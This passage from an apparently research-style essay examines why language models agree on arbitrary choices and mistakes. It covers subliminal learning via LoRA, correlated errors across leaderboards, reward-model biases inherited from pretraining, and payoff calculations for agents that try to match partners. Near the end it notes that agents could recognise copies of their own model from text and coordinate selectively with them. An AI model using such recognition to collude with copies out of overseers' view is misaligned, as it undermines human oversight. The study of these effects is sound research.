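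Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is also fragile. When Qwen's default instructions opened every training example and every test question, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers left those instructions out of the test questions, the same student mentioned wolves in 13% of its answers. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. An effect this unreliable is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between companies' models.

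### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice tests offer far more data than coordination games. Two models that both answer a question correctly must agree, but they can differ when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions.

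| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Extra agreement if one company made both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

The company effects come from a regression that controls for the models' accuracy. They are small next to the 27 to 30 points by which the average pair exceeds chance, so most of the agreement on mistakes also appears between models from different developers. Accuracy mattered more than the company on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared their mistakes about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

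The extra agreement between accurate models may support the shared-data hypothesis less strongly than it looks, because either of two other explanations could account for at least some of it. First, a wrong answer isn't an arbitrary choice. People who write test questions invent wrong options to tempt someone who half understands the subject, and the same option may tempt any reasoner at that level, whatever it has read. Second, errors in the answer key would also produce matching "wrong" answers, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

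Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. By comparison, two Llama models, one built on the other's text-only design, reached 97%. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. If one exists, a study that counted them as independent would mistake agreement between near-copies for agreement between models from different developers. Researchers studying how models from different developers coordinate should therefore check for such pairs rather than rely on company names.

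### Why copies might match more often

The agreement gap doesn't show that training text is unimportant, because developers' text differs too, and a gap could come entirely from those differences.

Models can keep different preferences from pretraining even when their later training is identical. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Developers make a reward model by retraining an existing language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. One developer had used the same judgements to make two reward models, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations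 of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models. Before any post-training, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards words about relationships and Llama 3.2 3B towards words about achievement. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models of various sizes from the two families, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did. The difference must therefore arise in pretraining. However, it may not come from the training text, because Gemma and Llama also differ in design and in the chance events of their training.

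Small random differences between options may be enough to make copies of a model choose alike, if the copies share them. Aharon and colleagues consider two players who agree on each option's salience, a number for how much it stands out, and who then add a small random amount to each number to break ties. If both players add the same random amounts, they almost certainly end up with the same favourite. Copies are in that position because their weights are identical. Models from different developers may assign similar salience but would add different random amounts, so their agreement is reliable only when the leading option is far enough ahead.

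The results on open questions fit this picture. Toyota was so strongly favored over other car manufacturers that different models nearly always matched on it, but the letters A and E were almost equally favored, and the models split between them. This picture also implies that copies of one model have their greatest advantage in matching on arbitrary choices, where no option is far ahead for everyone.

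Evidence from model families is suggestive but doesn't identify a cause. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that in a stag hunt without messages, groups drawn from four families never cooperated, while a setting with models from the same family reached 52.2% cooperation. The paper suggests similar training or architecture as a possible reason. But in a stag hunt, differences in caution could have the same effect as differences in conventions.

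### What post-training can change

Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse of their ChatGPT experiment. They trained two versions of the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on text written by Llama and the other on text written by Gemma. The classifier could tell the two versions apart 98.9% of the time. Together, the two experiments suggest that post-training text largely determines a model's style.

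Differences in style are a poor guide to whether two models make the same arbitrary choices. The classifier can add up many small clues over a long response, such as how often a model writes "certainly" or uses bold type, so two models could be easy to tell apart even if they always picked the same number. The opening word of a response is closer to a single choice. Given only the first word or word fragment, the classifier identified the right model about half the time, both among five chat models and among four smaller ones.

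Whether post-training also decides arbitrary choices depends partly on whether it rewards one option over another. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for reward-based training. If π(a) is the pretrained model's probability of answer a, r(a) is the reward for it and β is the strength of the training, the odds between two answers become:

π′(a) / π′(b) = [π(a) / π(b)] × exp(β(r(a) − r(b)))

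When both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds don't change. If a user asks for a number, an ideal reward would be the same for 17 and 15, so this kind of training should leave the pretrained model's mild preferences unchanged.

In Ansari's results, instruction tuning turned mild preferences into near-certainties. One possible reason is that a reward model inherits the preferences of the language model it started from. Suppose its reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the pretrained probability, r(a) = k log π(a). Tuning would then raise the original odds to the power 1 + βk, where β is the weight training gives the reward. With βk = 3, odds of 2 to 1 become 16 to 1. Such training would make copies of one model match more often, but different models would match more often only if they already favored the same choices.

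The supervised stage, in which a model imitates example answers, seems to make a model's answers more alike than the reward-based stages that follow do. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four models at different stages of post-training, using the 100 open questions of Jiang and colleagues. After the supervised stage, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same question was already above 0.7 for most questions. The reward-based stages raised it only slightly.

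Fortier and colleagues then tested how much the example answers determine a model's choices. They trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. The model still developed a favourite image for four of those five subjects, presumably from its pretraining.

In further runs, they added one metaphor for each subject and asked the model for 100 new ones:

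- If the added metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers.
- If it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it used a food, as in "Time is a sandwich", the food failed to catch on. The model kept comparing time to a river, in 48% of answers.

Five to seven repetitions of an implausible image for time were enough to make the model adopt it. So developers can give a model a new favourite image, but a stray example will mostly strengthen an existing one. The river was also the most common image for time among the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues compared, which suggests that pretraining gave many developers' models the same preference. But how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which one the model would favour.

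*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward training made different models' preferences more similar, which seems at first to contradict Christian and colleagues. The preferences were between two short texts added to the start of a user's question, with the response kept the same. Before reward training, each pretrained model had its own pattern of preferences. Perhaps the judgements used for training favoured some of these added texts but gave little guidance on whether love or freedom is the greater thing. In the formula above, the pretrained preference remains unless the reward distinguishes between the options.

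If that is right, different models should agree on choices that all developers train in the same direction, and disagree on choices that each developer trains differently. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* reports a possible example of such disagreement. When asked for the worst country, four of the five models answered "North Korea" and Claude answered "None", perhaps because its post-training discourages such judgements. Developers probably don't deliberately train choices among most numbers, labels and signals, so those choices depend on pretrained inclinations and whatever tuning happens to amplify.

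### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To find out which stage of training produces matching choices, a researcher would hold one stage fixed and vary another. The table lists four such comparisons and the closest existing evidence for each.

| What the two models share | What differs | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data, code and post-training | Random seed | Hanabi agents trained by self-play failed together; Other-Play agents in Yokai did not |
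| Pretrained model | Post-training text | Sun and colleagues: a classifier told the versions apart 98.9% of the time |
| Post-training text | Pretrained model | Sun and colleagues: 59.8%; Christian and colleagues: different favourite words |
| Language and culture | Documents | Hint-giving programs agreed on close associations but not on remote ones |

The language-model results in this table are about style and favourite words, and its coordination results come from simpler systems. The main coordination experiments with language models used released models, which usually differ in several stages of training at once.

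Ballestero and colleagues included models with a common origin, including Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had retrained to reason. When asked to name something without being told to match, copies of Llama 3.3 matched 68% of the time and copies of the DeepSeek version 37%, even though the DeepSeek version ran at a lower temperature, which normally raises agreement. When told to match, they reached 81% and 74%. Retraining evidently changed how much the model varied its answers. The study doesn't analyse pairs by origin, so it doesn't report whether these two models matched each other more often than unrelated models did, which would show how many of the original choices survived retraining.

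A small experiment could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by combining two pretrained models with two sets of post-training text to make four assistants. Of the six possible pairs, two share pretraining, two share post-training and two share neither. If the pairs that share pretraining matched on arbitrary choices almost as often as copies, and the others did not, pretraining would be the main source of conventions. Training each assistant again with a new seed would show how much of the remaining gap is due to chance. To test the shared-data hypothesis, the two pretrained models would also have to be trained with the same code on separate collections of text, since otherwise the network design would differ as well as the data.

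### From test results to deployment

Someone who deploys an agent may care less about causes than about how often it will match the partners it meets. Suppose 60% of agents run on model A and 40% on model B, and partners meet at random. Assume that copies of either model match 90% of the time, and take the 43% from *Can LLMs Coordinate?* as the cross-agreement. The overall match rate is then:

0.36 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.43 ≈ 0.67

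An agent running on model A matches its partner's choice 71% of the time, and an agent running on model B does so 62% of the time. If agents were instead split equally among five models, the overall match rate would be 52%, because four in five meetings would be between different models.

The 90% is an assumption, because the study that found 43% did not test copies. It is also high compared with the results of Ballestero and colleagues' matching task, where only Gemma 3 27B matched its copies more than 90% of the time and the average was 72%. With that average and their cross-agreement of 53%, both measured on the same questions, the 60/40 population matches 63% of the time. The two calculations give similar overall rates, but a test with copies would overstate the population's rate by 23 points in the first and only 9 in the second.

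Testing a model with copies of itself overstates how well it would perform with models from other developers, because the score includes agreement particular to that model. The test can't separate this from agreement based on conventions that other models share. An agent that scores 90% may follow widespread conventions or may only be consistent about its own. Further training against copies could then raise the score without making the agent any easier for others to work with.

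Such tests also usually give both copies the same prompt, whereas two users will word the same request differently. The wording seems to matter little for general ideas. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt lowered the average similarity of a model's answers only from 0.82 to 0.78. Wording may have more effect on exact choices.

Whether 43%, 67% or 90% is good enough depends on what a mismatch costs. Let G be the gain from a match, L the loss from a mismatch and F the value of a safe fallback. Trying to match is worthwhile if the match rate m satisfies:

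m > (F + L) / (G + L)

If a mismatch carries no penalty and there is no fallback to give up, any chance of a match is worth taking, as in most of the number and word games. With the payoffs of Cat & Dog (G = 10, L = 10, F = 5), the formula gives the 75% threshold that Hayler and colleagues' game requires. If a mismatch is a collision with a loss 99 times the gain from a match, and waiting is worth nothing, the agents need a match rate above 99%.

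The next table shows the average score for trying to match in a plain matching choice with many options, under the Cat & Dog payoffs. The safe fallback scores 5.

| Partner | Match rate, assumed 0.9 and measured 0.43 | Score | Match rate, Ballestero and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 0.90 | 8.0 | 0.72 | 4.4 |
| Another developer's model | 0.43 | −1.4 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| Random partner, 60/40 population | 0.67 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 2.6 |

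With the first set of rates, a developer who tested only copies would see an average of 8 points and conclude that the agent should try to match. In the mixed population, the same agent would average 3.5 points, less than if it had always chosen the fallback. With the second set, the fallback is the better choice even between copies.

Agreement between different developers' models can also be undesirable. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each use a language model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. If twenty employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer instead picked one of the available models at random, around 20% got none. Some of this gap reflects real differences between applicants, but using many developers' models did not make the decisions independent.

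In the matching choice with the first set of rates, an agent that could tell whether its partner was a copy could try to match with copies and play safe with all others. In the 60/40 population, 52% of meetings are between copies, so the agent would average 0.52 × 8 + 0.48 × 5, or about 6.6 points, which is more than either fixed policy earns.

It seems feasible for agents to recognize each other's underlying models if they exchange text before they choose. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five companies' chat models. It identified which model had written a response 97.1% of the time, and paraphrasing the responses lowered this only to 91.4%. Language models that have to judge without such a classifier may do much worse, since those tested by Kundu and colleagues rated one another as similar even when their answers to hard exam questions differed greatly.
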